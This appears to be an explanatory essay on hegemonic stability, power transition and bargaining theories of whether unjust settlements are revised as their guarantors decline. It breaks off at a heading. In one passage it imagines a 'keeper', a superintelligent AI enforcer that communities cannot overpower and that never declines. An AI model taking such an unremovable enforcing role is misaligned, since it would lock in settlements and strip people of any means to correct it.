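# Hegemonic decline, the revision of unjust orders, and the case of an enforcer that never declines

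## What is a guarantor of order, and why might its decline matter for justice?

A guarantor of order is a power whose strength upholds an arrangement among communities that one of them might otherwise overturn. The arrangement can be a border, a peace treaty, a trading system or a rule about who governs whom. No world government enforces these arrangements, so they have usually depended on strong states with an interest in keeping them. Every such state has so far weakened, at least relative to its rivals, and some unjust arrangements ended at about the same time. Showing that the weakening caused them to end is harder than the timing suggests.

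In a hypothetical case, two peoples share a river valley. After a war between them, a great power draws a line through the valley, gives the smaller people the port and most of the farmland, and keeps a garrison nearby so that the larger people cannot move the line. This partition is a settlement, meaning an enforced distribution of territory, status, rights or resources. A settlement is unjust if those who bear its burdens could reasonably reject it. Here the larger people could object that nobody consulted them and that they must feed more people from less land. Revision is any change in a settlement's terms, such as moving the line or opening the port to both sides. It can happen by force or by agreement, and for better or worse, so a massacre that emptied half the valley would also count.

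The great power may grow richer throughout its relative decline, which is a fall in its share of the world's capability. If it starts with 40 of the world's 100 units of capability and ends with 60 of 200, its capability has grown by half, but its share has fallen from 40 to 30 percent. This fall matters because a garrison deters only those who cannot match it.

A guarantor of order can be a regional power that watches over a single valley, while a hegemon is the leading state of a whole international system, strong enough to set and enforce its main rules. Joshua Goldstein notes in *The War/Hegemony Debate 2* that some scholars apply the word "hegemon" to failed conquerors such as Napoleonic France. More of them use it for the country that becomes the leading power after the conqueror's defeat, as Britain did in 1815.

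### Hegemonic stability theory

The best-known argument that order needs a strong guarantor comes from *The World in Depression* (1973), a history of the Great Depression by Charles Kindleberger, an economist who had helped design the Marshall Plan. Eichengreen and DeLong (2012) explain in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939* that he blamed the depth and length of the slump on the lack of any country both able and willing to steady the world economy. That country needed to keep a market open for goods that desperate sellers could not sell elsewhere, keep lending abroad in bad times, and supply cash in a panic. Britain had done these things before 1914 but was no longer able to by 1929, and the United States was unwilling to take over.

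The panic of 1931 began in Vienna, a minor financial centre. German banks held deposits there, and London merchant banks had lent to German banks and firms, so the panic spread to Berlin and then to London and New York. In *The 1930s and the 1980s*, Kindleberger (1988) considered who could have stopped it. The Bank for International Settlements was new and too small. The Bank of England said that Britain was too weak to lend more to Central Europe. The United States and France had not yet recognised their responsibilities abroad. The United States had the strongest economy of the period but did not step in, so strength alone does not make a country a guarantor.

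Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, argued that trade is most likely to be open while a hegemon is rising. He started from four things governments want: national income, growth, social stability and political power. If a state's economy is much larger and more advanced than its partners', the state gains income from open trade, and growth too while its lead lasts. It can move workers out of struggling industries fairly easily, which limits social instability. It also gains political power, because cutting off trade would hurt its partners more than itself. Small states tend to favour openness as well, because they gain so much from trade. Middle-sized states are less certain to favour it, but the hegemon can influence them by setting an example, offering access to its home market, or threatening ruinous competition in other countries' markets. It can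 also use force, though Krasner thought this inefficient and unlikely against sizeable states.

Nineteenth-century Britain used most of the methods on this list. In 1846 it repealed the Corn Laws, its duties on imported grain, and so gave continental growers a stake in the British market. Its 1860 tariff treaty with France led to a series of others. It also forced India into the system.

*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) distinguishes a benevolent strand of the theory from a coercive one. In the benevolent strand, as *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* summarises it, one state with far more resources than any other provides public goods to all the others. These are benefits, such as a stable monetary system, that reach everyone whether or not they pay. In the coercive strand, the hegemon uses its strength to make others contribute or comply. Snidal pointed out that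 both strands assume that the issues at stake are public goods and that states cannot act together without a leader.

A partition meets the first of these assumptions only in part. Peace in the valley may be a public good, but the port is not, because if one people holds it, the other does not. So the conclusion that everybody loses when the hegemon declines does not apply to settlements of this kind. The great power's decline may well hurt the smaller people and may benefit the larger one.

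The theory also has trouble with dates. Krasner checked it against six periods between 1820 and the 1970s, judging openness by tariffs, by the ratio of trade to national income and by how far trade stayed inside regional blocs. Three periods fitted:

- 1820 to 1879, when Britain rose and trade opened
- 1880 to 1900, when Britain slipped and trade closed somewhat
- 1945 to 1960, the years of American ascendancy

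The other three cases did not support the theory. Britain's share of world trade was 2.2 times that of its nearest competitor in 1880 but only 1.2 times by 1913. Britain still kept to free trade, and trade grew faster than incomes in the years before the First World War. Between the wars, the United States had the largest economy but raised its tariffs. After 1960, the American lead shrank while trade continued to open. In *Problematic Lucidity* (1997), Robert Keohane concluded that only half the cases supported the theory.

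Krasner attributed the lag to domestic politics. Decades of openness had enriched Britain's exporters and the financiers of the City of London, and had weakened the farmers who might have fought for tariffs. By the time free trade stopped suiting Britain as a state, the people who still benefited from it controlled policy. Governments kept to the old course until a crisis made it impossible, and for the British system the crises were the First World War and the Depression. Timothy McKeown, however, quoted in *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, doubted that hegemony explained trade openness at all and suggested that trade opens in times of general prosperity and closes in general depression.

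Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, gave a further reason why an order might outlast the hegemon that built it. He wrote about international regimes, the principles, rules and procedures around which governments' expectations converge in a field such as trade or money. Creating a regime is hard, and a hegemon often plays a large part. Maintaining one is easier because the members still share some interests and the rules are already in place, so a regime need not decay when the hegemon declines. Keohane (2016), in *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, recalled that he was answering people who expected the end of American hegemony to bring a new era of conflict.

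He had in mind cooperation that its members value, so they benefit when it lasts. But the same durability could preserve a bad bargain. Once the valley has land registers, courts and two generations of families who have planned their lives around the line, the line could remain even after the garrison leaves.

### Order and justice

Most of this debate concerned whether order would last. Hedley Bull, a theorist of international relations, also asked what was sacrificed for it. In *Order versus Justice in World Politics*, a chapter of *The Anarchical Society* (1977), he called order a value in world politics, but not the only one or necessarily an overriding one. The chapter's opening repeats, almost word for word, that of a 1971 essay reprinted in *Remembering Hedley*, which sets out the distinction between order and justice in full.

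Hedley Bull defined order as a pattern of relations that sustains the elementary goals of social life: some limit on violence, a presumption that people will keep their promises, and stability of possession. International order does the same for relations among states. The definition is deliberately minimal. France had order in this sense under the old monarchy and again after the Revolution, and possession can be stable regardless of how the possessor acquired the goods.

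He thought justice was too subjective to define, so he worked from the beliefs about it that people press in world politics. Some concern the rights of states and nations, such as equal sovereignty or self-determination. Others concern the rights of individuals, and a third group concerns the good of the world as a whole. A settlement can satisfy one of these and offend another. For example, a partition might give each of two nations its own state but drive thousands of people from their homes.

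In his argument, great powers supply order by imposing it on their own regions and managing the balance among themselves. They do so, he wrote, "at the price of systematic injustice" to smaller states and nations. His examples were Soviet dominance in eastern Europe and American dominance in the Caribbean. He did not regard this injustice as a malfunction. International law, for instance, condemns aggression but comes to accept its results, and by his account it treats treaties signed under duress as valid. He doubted that international law could work otherwise. In the valley, the garrison creates order by stopping the fighting and securing possession, and this also blocks the larger people's claim.

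The essay in *Remembering Hedley* is consistent with just change under strong orders as well as weak ones. Hedley Bull thought change could come without damage to order where the parties consent or the great powers broadly agree. He cited Britain's concession of self-determination to India and its suppression of the slave trade on the authority of the Congress of Vienna. He also thought a strong order could absorb violent challenges, as when the nuclear peace between the superpowers made the world safe for wars of national liberation. He put order first in the sense that no kind of justice is possible without a minimum of it, but he denied that this settles whether to prefer order or justice in a given case.

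### Three strengths of the decline thesis

The decline thesis is the claim that unjust settlements gave way because their guarantors weakened. It has some initial plausibility. Ikenberry, in *Power, Order, and Change in World Politics*, summarises Robert Gilpin's theory that leading states build orders to serve their own interests and that rising states later try to change them. Rising states have interests too, so the changes need not be just. But the thesis can mean three different things, and evidence that refutes one may not refute another.

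| Decline was... | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| necessary | No unjust settlement gives way while its guarantor is strong | Revision under a strong guarantor |
| sufficient | Once the guarantor declines, revision follows within a stated time | Decline without revision in that time |
| a factor that made revision likelier | Revision is more frequent under declining guarantors than under strong ones | No difference in the rates |

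Suppose, with invented numbers, that a historian finds 5 revisions in 100 decades when strong guarantors upheld unjust settlements, and 10 revisions in 50 decades when guarantors were declining. The 5 revisions under strong guarantors refute the claim that decline is necessary for revision. The 40 decades of decline without revision refute the claim that decline is sufficient, if revision was supposed to follow within ten years. The weakest claim, that decline makes revision more likely, is still consistent with these numbers, since the rate of revision was 5 percent a decade under strong guarantors and 20 percent under declining ones.

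Real evidence is messier. Without a deadline, nobody could refute the claim that a guarantor's decline is sufficient to bring down its settlement, because a defender can always ask for more time, and the trade record suggests that the wait can run to decades. The historian must also date the decline by something other than the loss of the settlement, or the argument becomes circular. To calculate the rates, she needs the settlements that survived as well as the famous ones that fell. Even a clear gap between the rates would leave the cause open. A war or a slump might both weaken a guarantor and rouse its subjects, much as McKeown thought prosperity and depression might explain what others attributed to hegemony. Or holding down the valley might have weakened the great power, in which case resistance came before decline.

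The question matters for artificial intelligence because an AI enforcer might break the historical pattern of decline. A keeper, as the term is used here, is a hypothetical superintelligent AI, far more capable than people at nearly every kind of thinking, that enforces the rules between communities and that those communities cannot overpower. If anyone could build a keeper to last, it might not age or face a rival. If unjust orders were corrected in the past because their enforcers declined, a keeper that never declined would remove that means of correction.

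How much the absence of decline matters depends on which version of the thesis is true. If decline was sufficient but not necessary for revision, its absence removes one dependable route, and others may remain. If decline only made revision more likely, injustices last longer without it. At the invented rates, and treating each decade as independent, an unjust settlement has about a 1 percent chance of surviving two centuries under a guarantor in constant decline, and about a 36 percent chance under one that stays strong. If decline was necessary, and is also necessary under a keeper, the chance of revision in any decade is zero and the settlement lasts as long as the keeper does.

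## Why has every leading power so far declined?

Every country that led the modern state system before the United States eventually lost its lead. In *War and Change in World Politics*, Gilpin (1981) tried to explain why, using a method from economics. He assumed that states act roughly as if they weighed gains against losses, even if statesmen never make the calculation. A state therefore tries to change the international system when it expects to gain more than it will lose by trying. He defined power as military, economic and technological capability only, leaving out morale and leadership because he thought they were often impossible to calculate.

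### Gilpin's theory

A rising state starts with an advantage over its neighbours, such as better weapons, better organisation or a more productive economy. Its first conquests or foreign markets bring in far more than they cost. Later ones bring in less, and as the state grows, people in some provinces begin to think they would do better alone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the great power in the river valley could collect 10 units a year in taxes from the lower valley and spend 4 holding it. The middle valley would yield 8 and cost 6, and the upper valley would yield 5 and cost 7. The great power takes the lower and middle valleys and stops. It expands until the marginal cost, the cost of the next step, reaches the marginal benefit. The system is then in equilibrium, because no powerful state expects to profit from changing it. Weaker communities may still hate the arrangement, but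 they lack the power to overturn it.

Gilpin wrote that this equilibrium would last indefinitely if the main states' interests and relative power stayed constant. But these change, and the cost of upholding the arrangement tends to rise faster than the leading state's ability to pay. He divided national income into protection, consumption and investment. As a society ages, protection and consumption take larger shares, leaving less to invest in future growth.

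Protection becomes more expensive partly because the most effective weapons tend to rise in price. Rivals also grow stronger, so the leading state must spend more to stay ahead of them. Its allies have little reason to pay their share, since the leader will defend the order anyway, in its own interest. Athens quarrelled with its allies over their share of the cost, as Britain did with its American colonists. Gilpin quoted an estimate by Harold and Margaret Sprout that American military spending in the 1950s and early 1960s was, in real terms, fifty to a hundred times what Britain had spent in the 1860s. The Sprouts thought Britain's spending had bought at least as much influence.

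Consumption also grows, which leaves less for investment. Ordinary people come to expect comforts that only the elite once had, and governments provide more for them, such as bread and circuses in Rome or medical care and pensions in modern states. Growth would tend to slow even without this pressure on investment, because every innovation eventually stops adding to output and workers in a mature economy move into services, where productivity rises more slowly than in manufacturing.

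Small differences in growth rates have large effects over time. If protection costs 10 percent of national income at the start, and its cost grows by 3 percent a year while income grows by 1 percent, protection will cost about 27 percent of income after fifty years.

The Dutch Republic is Gilpin's classic case. In the mid-seventeenth century it led Europe in finance and industry, but it then had to fend off more and more foreign enemies and raised land taxes to pay for fleets and armies. The taxes pushed up food prices, so workers demanded higher wages, and Dutch goods became less competitive abroad. Britain overtook the Netherlands, although the Dutch did not grow poorer in absolute terms.

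Gilpin's evidence on the cost of protection is mixed, however. He conceded that military power had taken a smaller share of national income in the modern world than in earlier ages. Rising protection costs may therefore explain the fall of Rome better than the decline of Britain. Slowing growth at home and faster growth elsewhere must explain more of the decline in modern cases.

Gilpin also thought that long success leads a dominant people to regard its privileges as natural. It then sees no reason to grant a challenger's just demands or to make sacrifices to defend what it has. E. H. Carr, a British historian, accused his countrymen between the wars of refusing the just demands of the Weimar Republic and later of being unwilling to die to stop Hitler. If Gilpin and Carr were right, a guarantor in decline will not necessarily become more generous to those who bear the burdens of its order.

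The leading state's techniques also spread to others. Germanic tribes learned Roman military skills, and Mongol horsemen acquired Chinese metallurgy. In modern times, trade and foreign investment carry industrial methods abroad. A latecomer can immediately adopt the best proven technique without the cost of developing it, while firms in the leading country still have money invested in older equipment. Gilpin thought a leader could slow this spread but never stop it. His examples ranged from Greek fire, a secret incendiary weapon of the Byzantine Empire, to nuclear energy.

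The result is a mismatch that Gilpin called disequilibrium. Power has moved, but the borders, the trade rules and the ranking of states still reflect the outcome of the last great war. The leading state is spending more than it can afford to uphold them, and a rising state finds them easier to challenge than before. How long this takes varies widely. The Byzantine and Chinese empires each lasted about a thousand years, and British hegemony about a century. By 1981 he already saw the American order under severe strain after a few decades.

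### Why the mismatch usually ended in war

A leading power in decline can try to raise more money or spend less. Higher taxes provoke resistance, and Gilpin noted that the French monarchy's attempt to fund its rivalry with Britain helped set off the Revolution. Using existing resources more efficiently works better, but people who profit from the old methods resist changing them.

The leader can spend less by giving up commitments, sharing the burden with allies or appeasing a rival. Britain did all three before the First World War. In the 1890s it settled a dispute over Venezuela's border on terms that suited the United States. It allied with Japan in 1902 and reached agreements with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. It could not reach one with Germany, the challenger it feared most.

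Retrenchment is risky because it reveals weakness. Allies look for a better deal from the rising power, and rivals press harder. Gilpin, drawing on Carr, also saw a problem with timing. While a leader is strong, nobody can make it concede anything. By the time a challenger can apply real pressure, it wants more than would once have satisfied it, and the leader fears that any concession will invite another demand. The leader may also conclude that it should fight while it still has the advantage. Gilpin thought that statesmen who had to choose between declining and fighting had most often fought.

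He called the result a hegemonic war, meaning a war that decides which state or states will dominate and govern the system. Such a war draws in nearly every state, and the combatants observe few limits. His modern examples were the Thirty Years' War, the wars of Louis XIV, the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon, and the two World Wars. A. F. K. Organski's power transition theory also links great wars to challenges against the leading state. After a hegemonic war, the victors redraw borders and rules to match the new distribution of power, which does not necessarily make them fairer.

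Gilpin distinguished changes within a system, which states often manage peacefully, from a change of the system itself. In the 1970s the oil-exporting countries took control of the world petroleum market from American and other companies, and the United States accepted this because its wider position seemed safe. But Gilpin knew of no dominant state that had willingly handed over leadership of a whole system to avoid war. Revising an unjust partition is usually a change within the system, so the great power in the valley might let the line move, or share out the port, if it could keep its position everywhere else.

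### Modelski's long cycle

Gilpin's pattern has no timetable, but the political scientist George Modelski proposed a cycle that takes about a century. *The Long Cycle of Global Politics and the Nation-State* (Modelski, 1978) defined a cycle as a recurring pattern that returns a system to an earlier condition. Modelski argued that since about 1500 one state at a time had kept order in the global system, and that each had gained this role in a long global war.

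Leadership in Modelski's sense depended on naval power, because for most of the period only a navy gave a state global reach. He and his colleague William Thompson therefore measured it by each state's share of the world's major warships. The table combines the wars listed in Rasler and Thompson's *Global War and the Political Economy of Structural Change*, Thompson's naval index, and the challengers named in Modelski's *The Evolution of Global Politics* (1995).

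| Global war | Leader that emerged | Years with over half of world naval strength | Challenger in the next global war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian and Indian Ocean Wars, 1494–1516 | Portugal | 1502–44 | Spain |
| Dutch-Spanish Wars, 1580–1608 | Netherlands | 1608–19 and eight later years up to 1642 | France |
| Wars of the Grand Alliance, 1688–1713 | Britain | 1719–23 | France |
| French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars, 1792–1815 | Britain | 1809–12, 1814–34 and ten later years up to 1890 | Germany |
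| World Wars I and II, 1914–45 | United States | from 1944 | not yet known |

These leading powers did not hold a naval majority throughout a century of leadership. Portugal had one for 43 years, the Netherlands for 20, and Britain for only five in its first term. Britain's average share between 1714 and 1750 was about 47 percent. Joshua Goldstein, who reports these figures in *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, adds that the index behind them counts different kinds of ship in different periods.

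Each cycle has four phases, and each phase lasts about a generation. Mandle (2025), in *Modelski’s Long Cycle Revisited*, explains them by how much states want order and how much of it anyone can supply:

- **Global war:** States badly want order, but nobody can supply it.
- **World power:** The winner of the war supplies order, and most states welcome it.
- **Delegitimation:** The leader still supplies order, but other states now feel safe enough to resent it.
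- **Deconcentration:** The leader is overstretched or has lost interest, power spreads among several states, and a challenger gathers allies.

Mandle dates delegitimation in Britain's second cycle from the Crimean War of the 1850s to the Boer War at the turn of the century. Britain won both wars, but struggled enough that emerging rivals saw they could challenge it.

The challenger has lost every one of these wars. As Rasler and Thompson point out, leadership sometimes passed to the old leader's ally instead, so a leader can lose its place even when its side wins. The Dutch fought Louis XIV alongside England, concentrated on the land campaigns and let the English navy take over at sea. Britain gave way to the United States in a similar way during the World Wars.

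Gilpin objected mainly that nobody had identified a mechanism that would produce a hundred-year cycle. Modelski had offered a "Buddenbrooks syndrome", after Thomas Mann's novel about a merchant family, in which one generation builds, the next consolidates and the third loses control. Gilpin found this no more convincing than an old saying that peace brings riches, riches bring pride and pride eventually leads to war. Yet earlier in the same book he had found some truth in the economic historian Carlo Cipolla's nearly identical remark about the generation that squanders a family fortune.

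Rasler and Thompson offer a better mechanism, based on innovation. Major new technologies and trades tend to appear in clusters, mostly in one economy first. Each leading economy has had at least two such clusters. Profits from the first pay for the navy that helps win the global war, and the second follows the victory. Britain's second term as leading power began with cotton textiles and iron and continued with railways and steam.

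The lead lasts as long as the pioneer has a near-monopoly on the new methods. Then others copy them, the new industries age, and firms whose products still sell reasonably well see little reason to gamble on untried ones. By the time the untried products have become less risky, another economy is ahead. For this reason Rasler and Thompson treat the protection costs that Gilpin stressed as a secondary cause. In their view, heavy military spending can speed up a decline already under way, but overcommitment results from decline rather than causing it.

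### Institutional inertia

Boswell (1995), in *Hegemony and Bifurcation Points in World History*, observed that hegemonies have lasted about fifty years on average. That is surprisingly long if rivals copy innovations so readily, because an innovator in a competitive market may gain a huge advantage but should soon lose it. Boswell tried to explain why hegemonies last longer.

His answer was institutional inertia. Firms sink capital into projects that pay off over decades, so they want to preserve the conditions that make those projects profitable. Firms that deal with them adopt similar structures. Governments protect these interests with taxes, tariffs, embargoes and sometimes war. After a global war, the leading state also writes the rules of the new international order so that other rich and powerful states share its interests as far as possible. All of this slows the spread of wealth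 and technology to competitors.

Military leadership alone does not produce such an order. Boswell pointed out that Portugal in the early sixteenth century and Britain between 1714 and 1739 had the dominant navy and the most important industries, but neither became the hegemon of the whole system. A leader also needs a war that has devastated its competitors and a peace that enough of them find worth keeping.

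The commitments that sustain a hegemon later hold it back. Its established industries resist new methods, so the next cluster of innovations tends to develop somewhere with less invested in the old methods. The hegemon also pays to protect long-distance trade, which benefits others without their paying. Boswell concluded that inertia builds up until decline is "essentially inevitable", but he did not think the whole cycle of hegemony was necessary or followed a fixed schedule.

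His account fits Krasner's finding that Britain kept to free trade long after its lead had shrunk. It also suggests how a hegemon's order might protect an unjust settlement. In the valley, banks and shipping firms with money invested in the smaller people's farmland and port would press the great power to defend the line.

### Testing the cycle

Modelski at first tied each cycle of leadership to a pair of long waves, each an upswing and downswing in the world economy lasting about fifty years. Goldstein asked why a cycle should contain two long waves rather than one or three, and why innovation should take a hundred years to wear down an order. He found no answer in Modelski's work, and by 1984 Modelski was treating the political and economic cycles as separate. Goldstein also complained that part of the evidence came from a list of political innovations that Modelski had selected himself.

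Scholars also disagree about which cases to count. The sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein recognised only three hegemonies: the Dutch from 1625 to 1672, the British from 1815 to 1873 and the American from 1945 to 1967. He looked for great land wars and so began with the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, which falls in the middle of Modelski's Dutch cycle. Goldstein sided with Wallerstein in a later chapter, *Continuity and Change*, partly because of the number of battle deaths. There were about 2.1 million in the Thirty Years' War, 2.5 million in the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars and 21 million in the World Wars, compared with 1.2 million in the War of the Spanish Succession, the last part of Modelski's third global war.

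The apparent length of the cycle depends largely on which wars are counted. The global wars in the table began 86, 108, 104 and 122 years apart, which suggests a cycle of about a century. Wallerstein's began 174 and 122 years apart, too uneven to suggest a cycle of any particular length.

Spectral analysis, a standard way to look for cycles, breaks a series into regular waves of different lengths and measures how much of the variation each accounts for. A century-long cycle should show up as a peak at 100 years. Conybeare (1990), in *A random walk down the road to war*, applied the method to 481 years of data on war and prices and found no evidence of cycles. War behaved like a random walk, in which each year's level equals the previous year's plus an unpredictable change. A random walk can drift upwards for decades and then down again, so its plot can easily look like a series of waves.

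Silverberg (2005), cited in Tausch's *War Cycles* (2007), analyzed the seapower index and a series of great-power battle deaths. Slow swings accounted for more of the variation than quick ones, as in many random processes, and no cycle length clearly stood out. Because of such criticism, Tausch spoke of tendencies or waves instead of cycles.

These tests cannot rule out every kind of cycle. Five centuries of data contain only five periods of a hundred years. Spectral analysis detects waves of fixed length, so it could miss a sequence of rise, war and decline that repeats at irregular intervals, as Boswell supposed it might. Goldstein thought that hegemony cycles seemed "completely inaccessible to quantitative statistical analysis". But Modelski's 1978 definition required regular behaviour and a potentially predictable pattern, and the evidence for that is poor.

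Forecasts based on the cycle, several of which Tausch collected, have had little success so far. In 1999 Christopher Chase-Dunn and Bruce Podobnik gave even odds of a global war by about 2020, with the United States fighting either a German-led Europe or Japan. That same year, Boswell expected one between 2010 and 2020. Neither war happened. This is only weak evidence against a forecast that gave even odds, though the choice of opponents now looks strange. Two other forecasts are still open. Goldstein placed the period of danger in the 2020s, and Modelski's 1995 table has the next decisive phase running from 2026 to 2050, although he hoped that something like an election might replace war by then.

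The decline thesis requires only that every guarantor eventually weakens, with or without a regular cycle. Even for that claim, the modern sample is tiny. On Modelski's list, three countries led the system and then lost their lead: Portugal, the Netherlands and Britain. If each had started with a one-in-three chance of keeping its lead permanently, there would still be about a 30 percent chance that all three lost it. Britain also led for two cycles in a row, and Modelski wrote that decline "may or may not occur" after a single term. The many empires that fell before 1500 make permanent leadership look much less likely than one in three, but they cannot show what would happen to a leader in very different conditions.

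### Is the United States declining?

Scholars have dated American decline to very different years. Wallerstein put the end of American hegemony in 1967, and Boswell put it in 1974. Modelski disagreed in 1981, arguing that the United States was still the most important single economy and that its deconcentration was decades away. After the financial crisis of 2008, many people again thought that the material basis of the American order was giving way. In *Hegemonic decline and hegemonic war revisited*, Wohlforth (2014) called this a "Gilpinian moment".

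Mandle's 2025 study compares recent trends in American and Chinese power with those of Britain and Germany between 1885 and 1914. He finds that the United States is declining on more measures of power than Britain did, and that China is gaining on every measure, faster than Germany did. But the United States leads China by more than Britain led Germany, and Mandle's statistical forecasts make it doubtful that China can come close to parity in the coming decades. He still considers a war possible in the near future, because leaders might misjudge China's strength or a regional war might draw in both countries.

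Mandle's figures give some support both to the view that the United States is in relative decline, because its shares are falling, and to the view that China is not about to replace it, because the remaining gap is large. He also acknowledges that his measures leave out alliances, perceptions and the power of attraction, so a government could gain or lose a good deal of influence without any change in the numbers.

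### Is decline inevitable?

Gilpin ended his account of hegemonic war by writing that the cycle "has always been thus and always will be", unless people destroy themselves or find an effective way to change the system peacefully. But he also explained that he used "law" to mean a general tendency that other developments may counteract. Wohlforth reads the theory as conditional, but stresses Gilpin's warning that no state can expect to lock in a favourable position. Rasler and Thompson see no reason in principle why a technological leader could not keep its lead indefinitely, though they think this improbable.

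Some states have held off decline for a very long time. For centuries, the rulers of Venice kept consumption down and moved money between defence and investment as circumstances required. Imperial China mostly increased production faster than the cost of keeping out invaders grew, partly because its people could settle new land on an open southern frontier. Both eventually fell, but their histories suggest that the pace of decline depends heavily on what a state does and where it is.

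The causes of decline also depend on circumstances that might not always hold. A third generation can squander an inheritance only if power passes from one generation to the next. Consumption crowds out investment when rulers must satisfy a population that expects more each year. The spread of technology weakens a leader only if others can learn from it, and military costs rise mainly because those others then become dangerous. Relative decline requires a rival, since one state's share can fall only if another's rises. Past leaders had mortal rulers, demanding populations and capable rivals, so their decline does not establish that a leader without them would decline too.

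Institutional inertia, by contrast, does not depend on aging, because any guarantor that invests heavily in one way of doing things may find it hard to change. But in Boswell's account, and in Rasler and Thompson's, a rigid leader loses its position because some other economy is free to try the new method first. If no competitor could do so, a rigid guarantor might remain in place, along with the settlements it had chosen to enforce.

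## How could a weakening guarantor let an unjust settlement be revised?

A guarantor's decline changes a settlement only if someone demands new terms and the guarantor grants them, fights over them or leaves.

### Power and dissatisfaction

Organski pictured world politics as a pyramid with one dominant country at the top. In his power transition theory, a serious conflict over the order requires a challenger that is both nearly as strong as the dominant country and dissatisfied with the order. A weak state cannot act on its resentment, and a strong state that likes the order has no reason to overturn it.

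A dissatisfied state, in Organski's sense, believes that the order denies it the status and rewards that its power should bring. It thinks it deserves more, but its claim may not be just. Germany before 1914, for example, resented its small share of colonies, but a larger share would have done nothing for the people living in them.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) used a narrower definition, in which a state is dissatisfied if it would rather fight than live with the status quo. A state can become dissatisfied just by growing stronger, because its chances in a war improve while the terms stay the same. A people that hates a partition counts as satisfied if it would do even worse by fighting. The definition helps predict when people will act, though it is a poor guide to how they feel.

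Near-equality is hard to identify. Organski and Jacek Kugler expected war when a challenger drew level with the leader. But as Copeland points out in *Cornell Studies in Security Affairs*, their own figures put Germany clearly ahead of Britain by 1913 and well ahead by 1939. Organski and Kugler found a better fit when they compared whole alliances. In the river valley, too, the odds would depend on who might join each side.

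### A bargaining model

War destroys things both sides want, so both could do better by agreeing beforehand on something close to its expected result. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, built a simple model to explain why they sometimes fail to agree. The model can also show when a settlement becomes vulnerable.

Let the port and farmland together be worth 1, and let the larger people, who bear the burdens of the partition, hold a share *s*. If they fight, they win everything with probability *p* and lose everything otherwise. Fighting costs them *c*, measured in the same units. A war is therefore worth *p* − *c* to them on average, and they challenge the partition when

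*p* − *c* > *s*

Suppose *s* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.2. While the garrison is strong, *p* is 0.2, so a war is worth nothing to the larger people and the partition holds. If the guarantor weakens until *p* reaches 0.5, a war is worth 0.3, three times what they have now, and the partition breaks.

The threshold is *p* = 0.3. A decline that raised their chances from 0.2 to 0.29 would not bring a challenge, but one that raised them above 0.3 would. Revision may therefore lag behind decline even without the inertia that Krasner and Boswell described.

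The two sides can revise the partition without a war. If the guarantor's side would also lose 0.2 by fighting, then at even odds a war is worth 0.3 to that side too. It would rather give the larger people any share below 0.7 than fight, and they would rather accept any share above 0.3 than fight. Both sides therefore prefer any new share for the larger people between 0.3 and 0.7 to war. Fearon used the same proportions in an example about $100. Two players can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 for an even chance at the whole sum, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

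The model does not determine where in this range the new share will fall. The guarantor will offer barely more than 0.3 if it can make a final offer, while the larger people will ask for almost 0.7 if they can make one.

Decline can also lower the cost of fighting. If the guarantor can no longer carry out harsh reprisals and *c* falls to 0.05, the larger people will challenge the partition even with *p* at 0.2. But a hegemon might lose a quarter of its share of world capability and still have plenty of troops for one valley, so *p* and *c* need not change. The larger people's odds can also improve while the guarantor is at its peak, if they find an ally or better weapons. In this model, a guarantor's decline is neither necessary nor sufficient for revision, though it makes revision more likely whenever it raises *p* or lowers *c*.

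Justice appears nowhere in the inequality. The table applies it to four invented groups, each with a fighting cost of 0.2.

| Group | Share held | Chance of winning | Value of war | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wronged, facing a strong guarantor | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | Settlement holds |
| Wronged, facing a weakened guarantor | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Group can demand at least 0.3 |
| Wronged, but still too weak after the guarantor declines | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | Settlement holds |
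| Strong, already holding a fair half | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Group can demand at least 0.7 |

A small, scattered or unarmed people might be in the third position however badly the settlement treats it. The fourth group has no just claim to more than it holds, but can extract at least another fifth of the good. If its neighbours needed a guarantor to keep their half, the guarantor's decline would make the settlement less just.

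A sense of injustice can indirectly affect both the cost of war, *c*, and the chance of winning, *p*. Fearon measured the cost relative to what each side stands to gain, so a people that cares intensely about its land has a lower *c*. A good cause may also attract foreign help, which raises *p*. But people can care just as intensely about a claim with no merit, and foreign governments have other reasons for choosing sides.

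### Why a bargain may fail

If both sides know the odds of winning a war and those odds are steady, the guarantor should give way. At even odds, conceding 0.3 leaves its side with 0.7, while fighting is worth only 0.3. Powell showed that under these conditions a state always prefers satisfying a dissatisfied rival to fighting it, however large the concession. The concession only has to match what the rival could expect from a war, so the side that offers it keeps everything saved by avoiding one.

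But the two sides may disagree about the odds. In the $100 example, if each player is certain of winning, each values war at $80 and no split can satisfy both. Talking may not resolve the disagreement, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength. Fearon recounts that many Russians underrated the Japanese military before the war of 1904. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had announced how good its forces were, and explaining its plans would have made those plans less effective.

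A declining guarantor has particular reasons to fight when its strength is in doubt. It may want to prove that it is stronger than it looks. If it upholds several settlements, giving way on one may encourage people to test it on the others.

Charles Doran and Wes Parsons found some evidence that changes of trend are dangerous. In *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, Goldstein describes their study of 77 wars that major powers started after 1815. Wars were more likely to become extensive if the power that started them was near a critical point in its rise or decline, especially where the pace of change shifted abruptly. Doran and Parsons thought that governments are most likely to misperceive and overreact at such moments. Goldstein was somewhat sceptical because he found parts of their method ad hoc.

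Uncertainty about the odds explains the start of a war better than its length. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. After five years of fighting, both sides usually know each other's strength well. Uncertainty also doesn't explain why Britain became less willing to satisfy Hitler in 1939 as it learned more about what he wanted. Powell therefore looked for reasons two sides might fight even with full information.

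The two peoples could make a deal over the port even though nobody can divide it. They could share its revenues, take turns running it, or let one keep it and pay the other. They could also draw lots. If a war would give the larger people the port half the time, a fair coin toss would give them the same chance without the harm of fighting. But the loser of the toss might refuse to hand over the port. Powell argued that the underlying obstacle in such cases is a lack of commitment, because at least one side cannot be trusted to keep a deal that both prefer to war.

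### The commitment problem

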